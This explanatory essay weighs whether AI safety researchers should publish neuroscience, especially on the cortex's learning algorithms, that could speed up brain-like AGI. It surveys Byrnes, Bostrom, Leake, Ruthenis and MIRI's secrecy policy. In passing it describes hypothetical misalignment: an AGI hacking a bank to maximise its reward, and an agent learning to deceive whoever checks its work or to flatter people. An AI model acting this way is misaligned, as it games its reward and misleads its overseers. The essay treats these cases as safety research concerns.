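# The capability hazards of publishing neuroscience relevant to brain-like AGI

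## Brain-like AGI, its two subsystems and the idea of a capability hazard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a future kind of AI that could figure things out and get things done across the whole range of human work, including science and business. Some AGI safety researchers study the human brain because engineers may one day build AGI using the brain's learning principles. Suppose one of these researchers discovers part of how the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, changes its connections as a person learns. Publishing the discovery could help colleagues predict more precisely how a brain-like AI would behave and look for ways to control it. But an engineer who only wants a more powerful AI could use the same paper to turn the learning rule into code, at a time when nobody knows how to make the resulting machine care whether people live or die. The researcher therefore has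 to decide whether to publish and, if so, how much.

A capability insight is an idea that helps people build more powerful AI. It becomes a capability hazard when its spread could lead people to build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them.

### What counts as brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written a fifteen-part series of posts on brain-like AGI, which he revised in 2026. In the announcement, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he argues that it is an open technical problem how people could safely use an AGI whose principles of learning and thinking resemble those of the human brain.

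Byrnes defines a brain-like AGI as one that contains algorithmic ingredients similar to those that give people common sense and the ability to work things out, and that can do what people do for the same underlying reasons. The definition applies whether engineers copied the ingredients from neuroscience or a machine learning team found them independently. Byrnes compares this to someone in 1870 guessing at the future of flight. The Wright brothers took a great deal from large soaring birds, but they left out the flapping and added propellers like those already used on airships. A brain-like AGI would similarly share some of the brain's workings without being a whole brain emulation, which is a detailed simulation of one particular brain, starting from a map of its connections (a connectome).

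Byrnes treats brain-like AGI as a threat model, meaning a danger to prepare for, rather than a plan. He likens himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, who expects earthquakes but doesn't like them. He thinks there is a well over half chance that people will eventually build an AGI brain-like enough for his analysis to apply, and he thinks such an AGI would probably kill everyone.

Brain-like AGI resembles the brain in how it learns, though the term can wrongly suggest a machine with a human character. Byrnes expects its motivations to be radically nonhuman unless somebody works out how to make them otherwise. He bases this on his division of the brain into two subsystems.

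### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, sorts parts of the brain by whether they start out useless. He says a part "learns from scratch" if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and if it becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. An artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths fits this description, and so does an empty flash drive, which yields nothing until someone writes to it.

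He assigns the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum to this learning subsystem, and defines the first two broadly enough to include the hippocampus and much of the amygdala. By his estimate, the learning subsystem makes up over 90 percent of the brain's volume, with about 80 percent in the cortex and striatum and about 10 percent in the cerebellum. The steering subsystem makes up the remaining volume, under 10 percent, and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its logic comes from the genome, and it works from birth.

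On Byrnes's account, the genome supplies the cortex's learning rules, large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns, but the cortex learns its content from scratch. He accepts that the steering subsystem also changes with experience. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. That circuit works like a counter, with perhaps a single adjustable number, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust millions or more.

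The steering subsystem can act by itself. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. A mouse could not safely learn this response by trial and error. For AI safety, the subsystem's more important job is to train the rest of the brain. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes it as mostly hardwired and as the source of the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape learning. Human and squirrel cortexes may run roughly similar algorithms, but humans end up pursuing social status and squirrels end up burying nuts because their brainstems reward different things.

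Byrnes includes the social instincts in the human steering subsystem. These are the innate reactions that underlie compassion, friendship, spite, status-seeking and norm-following. He argues that general intelligence does not need them, because high-functioning sociopaths understand the world, including ethics, without being moved by ethics as other people are. An engineer could therefore leave the social instincts out and still get a working AGI. At present the engineer would have little choice, since nobody knows in detail how these instincts work.

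The division is a hypothesis. Byrnes reports that many computational neuroscientists would probably accept most of it, but that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject it because they hold that the cortex contains innate specialised modules.

### Reinforcement learning

"Reward" here is a term from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A learner, called the agent, observes its situation and takes an action. The situation changes, and a rule called the reward function assigns the result a number, the reward. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over time.

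Since many good actions pay off only later, the agent also keeps a value estimate for each situation: its guess at how much reward will follow from there. An update rule corrects the guess after every step. A common one is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received in moving between them. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The expression in the outer parentheses is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect.

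For example, a robot mouse runs from point A to point B and then to a piece of cheese worth 1, with a learning rate α of 0.5, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and all values starting at zero. On the first run, the step from A to B changes nothing because B has no value yet. Reaching the cheese produces a prediction error of 1, so the value of B rises to 0.5. On the second run, B already has value, so the step from A to B produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of A rises to 0.225. Over repeated runs, the value of the cheese spreads back to earlier points on the path.

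This mouse learns only from what happens to it. A model-based agent also learns a model of its world, a set of expectations about what leads to what, and can use it to plan. Before acting, it uses the model to predict where several plans would probably lead and estimates how good each outcome would be. A person who decides against a shortcut because the bridge is probably closed is planning in this way.

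Byrnes holds that the human brain runs a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. He places the world model in the cortex and the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He traces every human desire, including hunger and the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the reward function. In his thought experiment, the programmers of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, set its reward function to always return zero. MuZero would then make random moves forever and would not start fighting for justice on its own.

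The source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot for the reward function, and its programmers could put anything there. They might reward the growth of a company's bank balance. Byrnes thinks this would work well for a while and then fail badly, once the system could raise the balance by hacking into the bank. A safer rule is hard to write because a goal like "cure Alzheimer's disease" is an abstract concept. If the system had formed that concept at all, it would store it somewhere in a huge mass of unlabelled learned content, and a programmer who writes the reward function beforehand cannot point to the right place. The genome likewise cannot specify which neurons will come to stand for "debt" or "descendants" in a particular person.

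### Knowing enough to build one

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), Byrnes argues that building a brain-like AGI would require far less knowledge than understanding the brain in full. He compares the knowledge needed with knowing how to train a convolutional network, a type of neural network used to classify images. He thinks many people confuse the two tasks when they conclude from the brain's complexity that brain-like AGI must be centuries away.

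To train an image classifier, an engineer needs a network layout, a large set of labelled pictures and a rule for adjusting the connections, usually gradient descent, which nudges each connection in whatever direction reduces the error. The engineer does not need to know what any single unit in the finished network responds to. Researchers who have looked inside trained networks have found a great deal of intricate structure that was produced by training, not designed by a human. On this view, an adult brain is a trained network, and most of what makes it bewildering is learned content. A builder can skip that content and let the machine learn its own.

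Byrnes also thinks the learning algorithms may be within reach because he expects them to be fairly simple. They have to exploit regularities that hold everywhere, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He finds it hard to see how a collection of special-purpose tricks could have let people invent quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in the world of their ancestors. The wiring plan is more complicated, and one study distinguished 180 areas in the cortex alone. But builders could copy much of the plan from published neuroscience, and some of it is probably dispensable, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and some people without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs.

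A builder who cares only about capability would also need only part of the steering subsystem, and could leave out compassion and the fear of spiders. Byrnes suggests that a curiosity drive might be enough, perhaps with an innate attraction to human speech and some signals that help organise the learning parts. He expects the engineering, debugging and training runs that follow to add only a couple of years. He estimates that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could come earlier or later.

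The image-classifier comparison is a good answer to people who point to the complexity of the adult brain, but it is weaker as evidence that AGI is near. A short algorithm can stay undiscovered for a long time. Nobody has worked out the brain's algorithms, so the claim that they are simple rests on general considerations about learning. Byrnes says only that there is no good reason to rule out success within 20 years, or even 5, and that it might take 100.

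A paper on one learning rule in the cortex may supply a noticeable part of what an AGI builder is missing if a modest set of algorithms is enough, but it would contribute very little if the builder needed a full account of the brain. Byrnes concludes that details of the learning algorithms help greatly to make AI powerful and hardly at all to make it safe, and he bases his ranking of research programmes on this judgment.

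### Where AI stands in December 2026

The leading AI systems of December 2026 are built on large language models (LLMs) and did not come from reverse-engineering the brain. LLMs are neural networks that first learn to predict text and then go through further training, including reinforcement learning. These AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision, and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

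Byrnes nevertheless believes that general AI will need another paradigm. For example, he wrote in early 2026 that the LLMs of the time would fail badly at founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He attributes most of what LLMs can do to imitation of human text, which he thinks makes them fairly well behaved but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AGI would lack both the limit and the good behaviour. Models have improved since he wrote, so the example is less convincing than the argument about imitation.

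Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who is also looking beyond LLMs. His loosely brain-inspired designs predict a compressed, abstract summary of what comes next instead of the next word or pixel. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a new paradigm wouldn't change the outlook much because it may not be very new. The human brain is a neural network, the essay argues, so AGI will very likely be one too, and it may build mostly on the same earlier work as today's chatbots. How far AGI departs from LLMs matters to the publication dilemma, because a discovery about the cortex adds little to the danger if LLMs reach general intelligence first without it.

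### Information hazards and the order of discoveries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for such dilemmas. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes hazards by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb can work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts, when someone points out which of them are potent.

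A new learning rule for the cortex would mostly be an idea hazard. Engineers would need only the principle, which a blog post can explain, and not the researcher's recordings from neurons. A respected safety researcher could create an attention hazard by singling out one neglected paper, among thousands on the cortex, as the one that matters for AGI.

An older case shows how easily such information becomes public. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The result soon appeared in the open literature. Bostrom doubted that anyone could contain information from open research programmes, however dangerous it was.

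AI safety researchers also use the narrower word exfohazard, for information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if widely known. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, a post about whether to publish safety work, defines it as information that people should not leak, and argues for caution, saying that seemingly trivial breakthroughs have driven progress in AI. The cortex finding fits the word well because the researcher can know it without harm, and the danger comes from readers learning it.

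An alternative to secrecy is differential technological development, a term Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Bostrom assumed that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but people can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and in what order. A brain researcher applying this principle would ask which discoveries should come first, and how much earlier a dangerous one would arrive because of a given publication. That difference is called the counterfactual acceleration.

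In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) examines how well the principle holds up. He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since an imperfect barrier can still be worth having, like the lock on a front door. His main concern is that technologies are hard to sort into protective and dangerous ones. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought the American plan of the 1980s would make a first strike more tempting. Some well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, and others that they are obviously dangerous. Bostrom's own paper recommended hastening superintelligence because it could help against the risks of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would call it protective today. He wants several independent judges to assess each line of work and reassess it regularly.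 Such judges could disagree about research on the hypothalamus, because it might show how to give an AGI something like compassion but might also supply reward signals that a builder still lacked.

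## The case for studying the brain's drives first and its learning algorithms last

Byrnes ends his series on brain-like AGI with a list of open research problems, last revised in January 2026. He scores each research programme out of five stars for how much he wants people to work on it, and he gives minus five to unravelling the details of the brain's learning algorithms. He wants people to find out whether and how they could use a brain-like AGI safely, long before anyone can build one.

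### The star ratings

Several of the programmes concern alignment, the problem of giving an AI motives that people can live with.

| Research programme | Stars | Byrnes's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | 5 | Human morality grows out of them, and hardly anyone studies how the brain computes them |
| Work out how an AGI should apply a concept such as "helpful" to unfamiliar cases | 5 | An AGI that likes a concept may still stretch it in ways its makers would reject |
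| Design reward functions for AI | 4 | The field is tiny and has few ideas; work aimed squarely at alignment earns 5 |
| Build a secure, easy-to-use test environment for AGIs | 3 | He knows too little about the subject to be its champion |
| Check the neuroscience behind his own series | 3 | The series depends on it, but parts of the work come too close to the learning algorithms |
| Unravel the details of the brain's learning algorithms | −5 | It would help people build an AGI before they know how to use one safely |

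Byrnes takes the danger seriously enough to give a low score to the programme that would check his own neuroscience. He makes bold claims about how the brain works and tells readers to throw out the rest of the series if those claims are wrong. Yet he takes a star off the programme because anyone who tests whether the cortex learns from scratch will sooner or later ask how it learns. He still wants people to check his claims, but he accepts some extra doubt about them so that fewer people look into how the cortex learns.

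A negative score is less unusual than it looks. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes writes that practically everyone in AGI safety thinks many colleagues are pursuing projects that would make the situation worse if they succeeded, and that his own colleagues probably think the same of him.

The five-star programme on social instincts aims to find particular circuits in the steering subsystem. Byrnes expects each to use a fairly simple rule to turn certain inputs into a certain innate reaction. Researchers would have to identify these rules and then explain how a lifetime of learning builds a person's social and moral thinking on top of them. In his review of 2024, also titled *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes calls this his main project. That year he published a sketch of how drives such as compassion and norm-following might work. In 2025 he added accounts that trace compassion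 to a "sympathy reward", and status-seeking and norm enforcement to an "approval reward".

### The argument from order

Byrnes doesn't object to people ever understanding the cortex. He objects to their understanding it too soon. Step by step, his argument runs:

1. Whoever understands the brain's main learning algorithm can build a powerful AGI with it, whether or not the reward function is a good one.
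2. With the reward functions that people know how to write today, such an AGI would not care whether humans live or die.
3. Social instincts make at least some humans kind, so an account of how they work may show programmers how to write a better reward function.
4. An account of the social instincts does little to help anyone build a powerful AGI.
5. Once somebody has the learning algorithm, there will be too little time left to start working out the instincts.

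He concludes that people should understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, ideally a very long time before. If understanding of the cortex came first, programmers would be experimenting with code capable of AGI. They might sincerely want to give the AGI compassion, but they wouldn't know what code to write.

The order matters much more if researchers have little time to study the drives after learning how the cortex works, and Byrnes thinks they would have two years at most. He expects brain-like AI to look like an obscure research topic until zero to two years before it outperforms people at nearly everything. The research left to do in that period might take no more than 30 person-years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario, which estimates millions of person-years for the same period.

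Byrnes has several reasons for expecting such a short interval. Neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the brain's workings in fine detail, and engineers who had grasped the main idea could search those papers for any trick they still lacked. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AGI that thinks as well and as fast as a person, and that the training would take a thousandth of the computation that went into large language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then attempt it, and governments could not watch them all.

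These figures rest on Byrnes's own judgement of what the brain computes. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes of memory, several thousand times what a gaming card holds. A machine would need far less if it could learn equally well with fewer connections, but nobody knows whether it could. If building a brain-like AGI took a large data centre, governments could more easily find the builders and slow them down, which would give people working on the drives more time to finish.

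In his 2025 review, Byrnes describes when developers would need the results. At first they try obvious reward functions. When the AI misbehaves, they switch it off, fix the problem and try again, as reinforcement learning researchers have always done. This works while the AI is weak but eventually fails as the AI becomes more capable, and the failure could be catastrophic. Developers who notice the danger in time might search the literature for a reward function that still works, and Byrnes wants them to find one.

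He is much less sure that the social instincts will provide it. He has some hope because humans have these instincts and a few humans turn out wise and kind. If humans can build a society that leads to a good future, he reasons, then sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone does. But he worries that the instincts may have good effects only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power, and an AGI might do neither. His alternative is to train particular desires into the AGI, such as a wish to obey the law or to invent a better solar cell. He sees severe problems with that plan too, partly because the AGI would keep learning, and its desires might change as its concepts did.

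These doubts weaken the case for giving social instincts five stars, but not the case for the minus five. Training desires into an AGI is also an unsolved problem, and the people working on it would need time before the learning algorithm becomes known.

### What neuroscientists study now

Byrnes thinks neuroscience is proceeding in the wrong order. He says almost all of the best researchers with a talent for AI and algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They are interested in the steering subsystem only at the few places where it connects directly to the learning parts, such as the midbrain cells that release dopamine.

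A scientist can study how a rat's brain learns from reward without asking how the brain decides that cheese is good. The experiment only needs one thing that rats like, such as cheese, and one that they dislike, such as electric shocks. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain uses rewards to learn, and practically none that directly address how it calculates those rewards.

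The exceptions tend to be medically important. Scientists know a great deal about the hypothalamus circuits for hunger because those circuits bear on obesity, but they have had no comparable medical reason to study the circuits for friendship or spite. Animal research may not fill the gap, since Byrnes suspects that humans' innate social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

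He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand. It consists of about 100 million similar units, most with about six layers, so one good explanation might cover nearly all of it. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that each need their own explanation. Byrnes therefore welcomes better brain mapping, which he expects to help more with these circuits than with the cortex.

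The history of the field only partly supports this claim. Scientists have spent decades and billions of dollars on the cortex, and Byrnes reports that dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another. Nobody has made a comparable effort on the social circuits of the hypothalamus, so nobody knows how quickly researchers could work them out. A safety researcher would also need to understand only the circuits that matter for social behaviour, and could ignore those for body temperature or thirst. Even if the two tasks were equally hard, Byrnes would still have reason to worry, because most of the talent is working on the cortex.

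In an interview with Liron Shapira, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), Byrnes recalls hearing a podcast in about 2019 with Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur turned brain theorist. Hawkins said that the neocortex was more or less one uniform learning algorithm, that he was well on his way to understanding it, and that he would use it to invent AGI. Byrnes doubted that Hawkins was close. But it seemed to him that nobody in AGI safety was asking what would follow if Hawkins was right about the cortex, so he began teaching himself neuroscience to find out.

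### Whether the cortex should wait

Understanding the drives before the cortex would not help much if both discoveries came next year, so Byrnes also asks whether it would be better to understand the cortex earlier or later in calendar time, and he weighs three considerations.

One consideration is that if AGI arrives later, alignment researchers have longer to work out how to make it safe. Byrnes thinks this is very important and a strong reason to favour delay.

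Another consideration is that the longer the cortex is not understood, the more likely it is that an unrelated line of research will produce a different kind of AGI first. This does not shift Byrnes's view much in either direction.

The last is that the rest of the world will change in the meantime. Rivalry between countries and companies could ease or worsen, and computer security could improve or decline. Chips will probably become better and cheaper, unless a war destroys the factories in Taiwan. LLMs will improve and spread. Each year also brings some chance of an engineered pandemic. Byrnes can't find a strong reason among these changes to prefer that people understand the cortex earlier or later. He hopes it happens later because more research time is needed.

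Cheaper chips are a possible reason not to wait. Far more computing power would be available for a discovery made in 2045 than for the same discovery made in 2030, so more people could use it and scale it up faster. On Byrnes's estimates this makes little difference, because he thinks ordinary hardware is already good enough. Someone who expects a brain-like AGI to need a large data centre has more reason to worry about delay.

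Delay also helps only if researchers use the time well. Byrnes compares his work on alignment in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud, although he kept a growing list of things he had learned. He thinks the field is making progress but is nowhere near ready, and he puts the probability that AI leads to disaster at about 90 percent. Someone that pessimistic will value an extra year of research highly, even if the research is slow. Byrnes also thinks that people predicting which technologies to speed up can hope, at most, to do better than chance.

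LLM progress since then has made his second consideration more pressing. If LLMs become AGI first, delaying our understanding of the cortex gives alignment researchers no extra time. Byrnes accepts that he could be wrong about LLMs and encourages others to plan for that case. He compares his work to a hedge, because far fewer people are preparing for an AGI that learns as the brain does.

### What Byrnes publishes and what he leaves out

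Byrnes follows the ratings in his own writing. He writes freely about the drives and says as little as he can about the details of the cortical algorithm. He admits that his silence can't slow the field down. In borderline cases, he also considers whether others would soon publish the same idea.

A reader asked him whether he would publish everything he learned about the social instincts. The reader feared that the results would help people build AIs with better social skills and would raise the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

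Byrnes answered that he expected his results to be publishable. He thinks social instincts mainly affect what someone wants and have little to do with social skill. An intelligent agent with no instincts about engines can learn how a car engine works and use that knowledge to control it, and it could learn to manipulate people in the same way.

The fear about suffering was harder to answer. The reader imagined a developer who copied a published reward function for social instincts, assumed nothing else was needed, and produced an AI with a warped version of human concern. Such an AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions, which could be worse than one with no interest in people. Byrnes replied that developers will probably give their AIs motives with some distorted relation to human values whether or not he publishes, and he would rather they had tools to understand and control what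 they were doing. He thinks publishing would reduce the risk on balance, but he says the considerations are hard to quantify and reasonable people could disagree. He offered to email his rough notes on the question.

He also allowed for a small chance that part of the explanation would speed up AGI. This could happen if explaining some feature of the social instincts required explaining how the learning algorithm works. In that case, he said, he would probably publish as much as he could and leave out the dangerous part.

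In his more recent writing, he does not identify anything he has left out for this reason. His review of 2025 describes eight strands of work, from the neuroscience of compassion to the economics of superintelligence, and mentions no result withheld as dangerous. His plans for 2026 include pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, which is close to something a developer could use. He has also tried to widen his readership. In 2025 he turned the series into a 200-page document and put it on a preprint server, because some people could not or would not cite blog posts.

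Some of Byrnes's public claims could interest an AGI builder. In 2025 he wrote that the cortex is the "secret sauce" of human intelligence, that its algorithm is probably fairly simple, and that an AGI based on it could run on cheap hardware. He did not say what the algorithm might be. But if many engineers believed him, some would presumably start looking for it, which is the kind of attention hazard that Bostrom described. The added danger is probably small, because the theory that the cortex is uniform dates from the 1970s and Hawkins has promoted it to large audiences. Byrnes also needs these claims to warn people, since he can hardly persuade anyone to prepare for a brain-like AGI without explaining why he thinks one is possible.

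He expects that progress from a newly discovered brain-like AI to superintelligence would be even faster if the public learned how the AI worked. But he recognises that secrecy has drawbacks too. If the discoverers kept this knowledge to themselves, the public could not assess the danger and most alignment researchers could not help.

### One researcher among thousands

Thousands of scientists study the cortex, so one person's restraint may make little difference. Suppose 2,000 equally able people are looking for the cortex's learning algorithm and expect to find it in 15 years, with their speed proportional to their number. If one of them leaves, the expected discovery is delayed by less than three days. Now suppose ten people are studying the social instincts and, under the same assumptions, also expect to succeed in 15 years. An eleventh would bring their expected success forward by about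 16 months.

The numbers are invented, but they show that a researcher can have a much larger effect by joining a neglected field than by leaving a crowded one. Byrnes's advice to study the drives therefore still holds despite the objection. The score of minus five for work on learning algorithms is harder to justify on these figures, since an effect of three days would merit a score only a little below zero.

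Byrnes could reply that his ratings are advice to everyone who reads them, and that a group can delay the discovery more than one person can. If 200 of the 2,000 researchers followed his advice, the expected discovery would move back by about 20 months. He could also reply that researchers don't contribute equally. He expects a small group to take the decisive step, working with toy models and publishing its papers and code openly. If the algorithm is simple, one good idea could supply most of what is missing, and the person who had it would contribute far more than an average researcher. A safety researcher whose readers include AI engineers might also have more influence than a neuroscientist writing for other neuroscientists.

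Human researchers may also do a smaller share of the search in future. In 2025 Byrnes predicted that LLMs would help people find a new kind of AI only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. In Liron Shapira's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes conceded that he would probably have been surprised by how much LLMs could do, though he still thought they struggled with problems far from their training data. If AI systems can work out the cortical algorithm from published papers, human restraint will delay its discovery by less than calculated. The same systems could speed up research on the drives, but only if someone asks them to.

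### Making an algorithm safe without studying it

A second worry is that someone who avoids studying the learning algorithm may misjudge how to make it safe. A reward function's effects depend on how the learner forms concepts, assigns value to them and revises them later. The same reward for pleasing people might produce honest helpfulness in one learner and flattery in another.

Byrnes's experience lends the objection some support. He finds alignment harder than neuroscience partly because neuroscientists have plenty of experimental evidence to draw on. Alignment researchers have little, because no brain-like AGI exists yet. He also remains confused about what would happen to an AGI's desires as it kept learning, and more detailed knowledge of the algorithm might well help with that.

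He does not ignore learning altogether, however. He assumes that a brain-like AGI would use some form of model-based reinforcement learning, a large and public field of computer science. By early 2026, he told Shapira, he had spent about six months relating what he had learned about social instincts to that field and trying to understand reward functions in general. Researchers can study some failures at this level without knowing what each layer of the cortex does. For example, an agent rewarded only for the visible results of its actions may learn to deceive whoever is checking them.

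Byrnes also distrusts safety as a reason for working on more powerful algorithms. He says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to invent a successor to LLMs describes the work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability", "robustness" or even "interpretability". He believes most of these researchers are sincere but mistaken, and that their work brings the danger closer.

Even so, some alignment problems may be impossible to solve until people know the algorithm in detail. Byrnes hopes to do as much as possible beforehand because he expects little time afterwards. He doesn't think the new AIs could do the alignment research themselves, since any capable enough to help would find it much easier to invent superintelligence. If he is right about the two years, a decade of slow work without the algorithm is more useful than a few hurried months with it. If the interval is instead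 ten or twenty years, researchers could study the real algorithm and test their ideas on weak versions of it, and avoiding it now would deprive them of useful knowledge.

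## The case for keeping capability insights private by default

Byrnes keeps quiet about the brain's learning algorithms and publishes most of his other work. Some people in AI safety go further and would keep private, by default, almost any insight into how intelligence works. They would tell a few people they trust, and publish only if they had a particular reason to.

### Leake's argument

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Tamsin Leake, who founded the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, urged researchers to discuss their ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust.

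Her argument begins with the claim that building a superintelligence that is safe for people is much harder than building one of any kind. She thinks every alignment plan is only a few changes away from an unaligned design, and that no plan fails harmlessly when its builders make a mistake. An engineer who borrowed most of a safety researcher's design and got the rest wrong could still end up with a powerful AI.

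Next she considers who would use a published idea. Far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and the builders have far more resources. She suspects that alignment researchers reason better on average and so already have more of the ideas they need, in which case a new idea would help them less than it would help the builders.

Her last premise is that people can rarely tell in advance which ideas will make things better. For example, research that makes AI easier to understand helps anyone who works on AI, whatever their goals. If authors can't tell which side an idea will help, and the builders are more numerous and need it more, the safer guess is that it will help the builders.

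Leake therefore asks whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. A paper that brought a solution to alignment forward by one month and superintelligence forward by two would fail this test, even though it contributed to safety. She makes no exception for papers with small effects, because those effects add up. She also rejects the excuse that an idea is already public. If engineers are making 85 percent of the possible use of an idea, she would rather not draw their attention to it and raise that to 87 percent.

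She admits that alignment researchers have no good system for sharing work privately, and advises those without one to keep their ideas to themselves. That would make alignment harder to solve, but she thinks it would be better than casually posting research, as researchers do now.

In the discussion that followed, Leake described a more modest aim. She wanted people to weigh the decision to publish, because she thought many either overestimated the benefits or never considered the harm. She also thought that research on what goals to give an AI was usually good to publish, unlike research on how to make an AI adopt them. Byrnes's work on the social instincts covers both, since he wants to know what human drives aim at and how a programmer could write something similar.

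The premise about numbers helps Leake less than it seems to. One commenter estimated that people working directly on capabilities outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one. If the two groups are equally able, AI progress would speed up by less than 10 percent even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing, and safety research slowed by half as a result, safety would lose much more than capabilities would. The case for not publishing is stronger if safety researchers produce ideas that are unusually useful for capabilities. Another commenter gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped OpenAI turn erratic text predictors into a popular product. The first commenter doubted that the example showed safety researchers' ideas to be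 unusually useful in this way.

Leake's claim about who needs ideas more is also open to doubt. An engineer can test a new trick by checking whether the network makes fewer errors. Alignment researchers have few such tests, so they may depend more on criticism from colleagues, which supporters of open publication emphasise.

Beginners find it especially hard to judge which research is dangerous. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a newcomer's post that recommends similar caution, now opens with a note in which the writer withdraws much of the advice. The writer had been too new to the field to make that judgement, and had tried so hard to avoid advancing capabilities, even slightly and indirectly, that their own progress suffered.

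### Ruthenis's rule for the listener

People who share ideas in private need to agree on what the listener may do with them. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about alignment, proposes that if a colleague tells you an idea they consider an exfohazard, you should keep it to yourself even if you think it is wrong, trivial, or common knowledge. The exceptions are if you already knew the idea or your own research later leads you to it.

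The reason to keep capability insights private by default is that nobody knows whose view of the danger is right. Alignment researchers disagree so much about how AI could go wrong that one person's view can look ridiculous to another. One view is presumably closest to the truth, but most researchers find it unconvincing and believe their own instead. If they all shared whatever seemed harmless to them, the person who was right could not discuss a dangerous idea without risking a leak, and would have to work alone.

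The exception keeps the rule from becoming absurd, since otherwise a stranger could forbid you to mention birds ever again by declaring them an exfohazard. With the exception in place, people who hear a secret are no more likely to spread it than they were before, though Ruthenis admits that this is only mostly true. Hearing the secret might lead a listener towards a line of research that produces the same idea, and the listener might then sincerely believe that they had found it independently.

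One commenter called the policy terrible because, if Alice described her research to you and Bob thought it was dangerous, you would have to keep quiet even though Bob had no part in the conversation. Some people consider nearly everything about AI an exfohazard, so everyone would end up deferring to the most worried person in the field.

Leake replied that the commenter had misread the rule, and Ruthenis agreed. Only the judgement of the person who told you counts, so if Alice is happy for you to repeat her work, you may do so even if Bob thinks it is dangerous. The commenter then restated the rule more exactly, saying that if someone tells you an idea they consider exfohazardous, you must not repeat it until you would have learned it anyway. So if you would have made the discovery yourself a week later, you have to stay silent for only a week.

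The commenter still thought this added little to the ordinary duty to keep a confidence. Ruthenis disagreed because people accept that a personal secret belongs to the person who shares it, but tend to regard the danger of an exfohazard as a question of fact. They may feel free to ignore a colleague's request for secrecy if they think the colleague is wrong about the danger.

The reply addresses Bob's case, but the rule would still give anxious people considerable power. A worried researcher who talks to many colleagues can silence all of them on a subject, and some may avoid the conversation for that reason. The time limit also depends on the listener's honesty, because nobody can check when the listener would have found the idea alone.

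### Closed research at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit and one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, made secrecy its default in 2018. Its head, Nate Soares, explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most new results would stay inside the institute. Staff would have to explicitly decide to release one, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

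Soares gave several reasons, some unrelated to danger. MIRI's researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and alignment, and he thought their half-finished thoughts would be of little use to anyone else. He compared them to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. Keeping the work private would also save MIRI's staff the time they had spent explaining and defending their intuitions.

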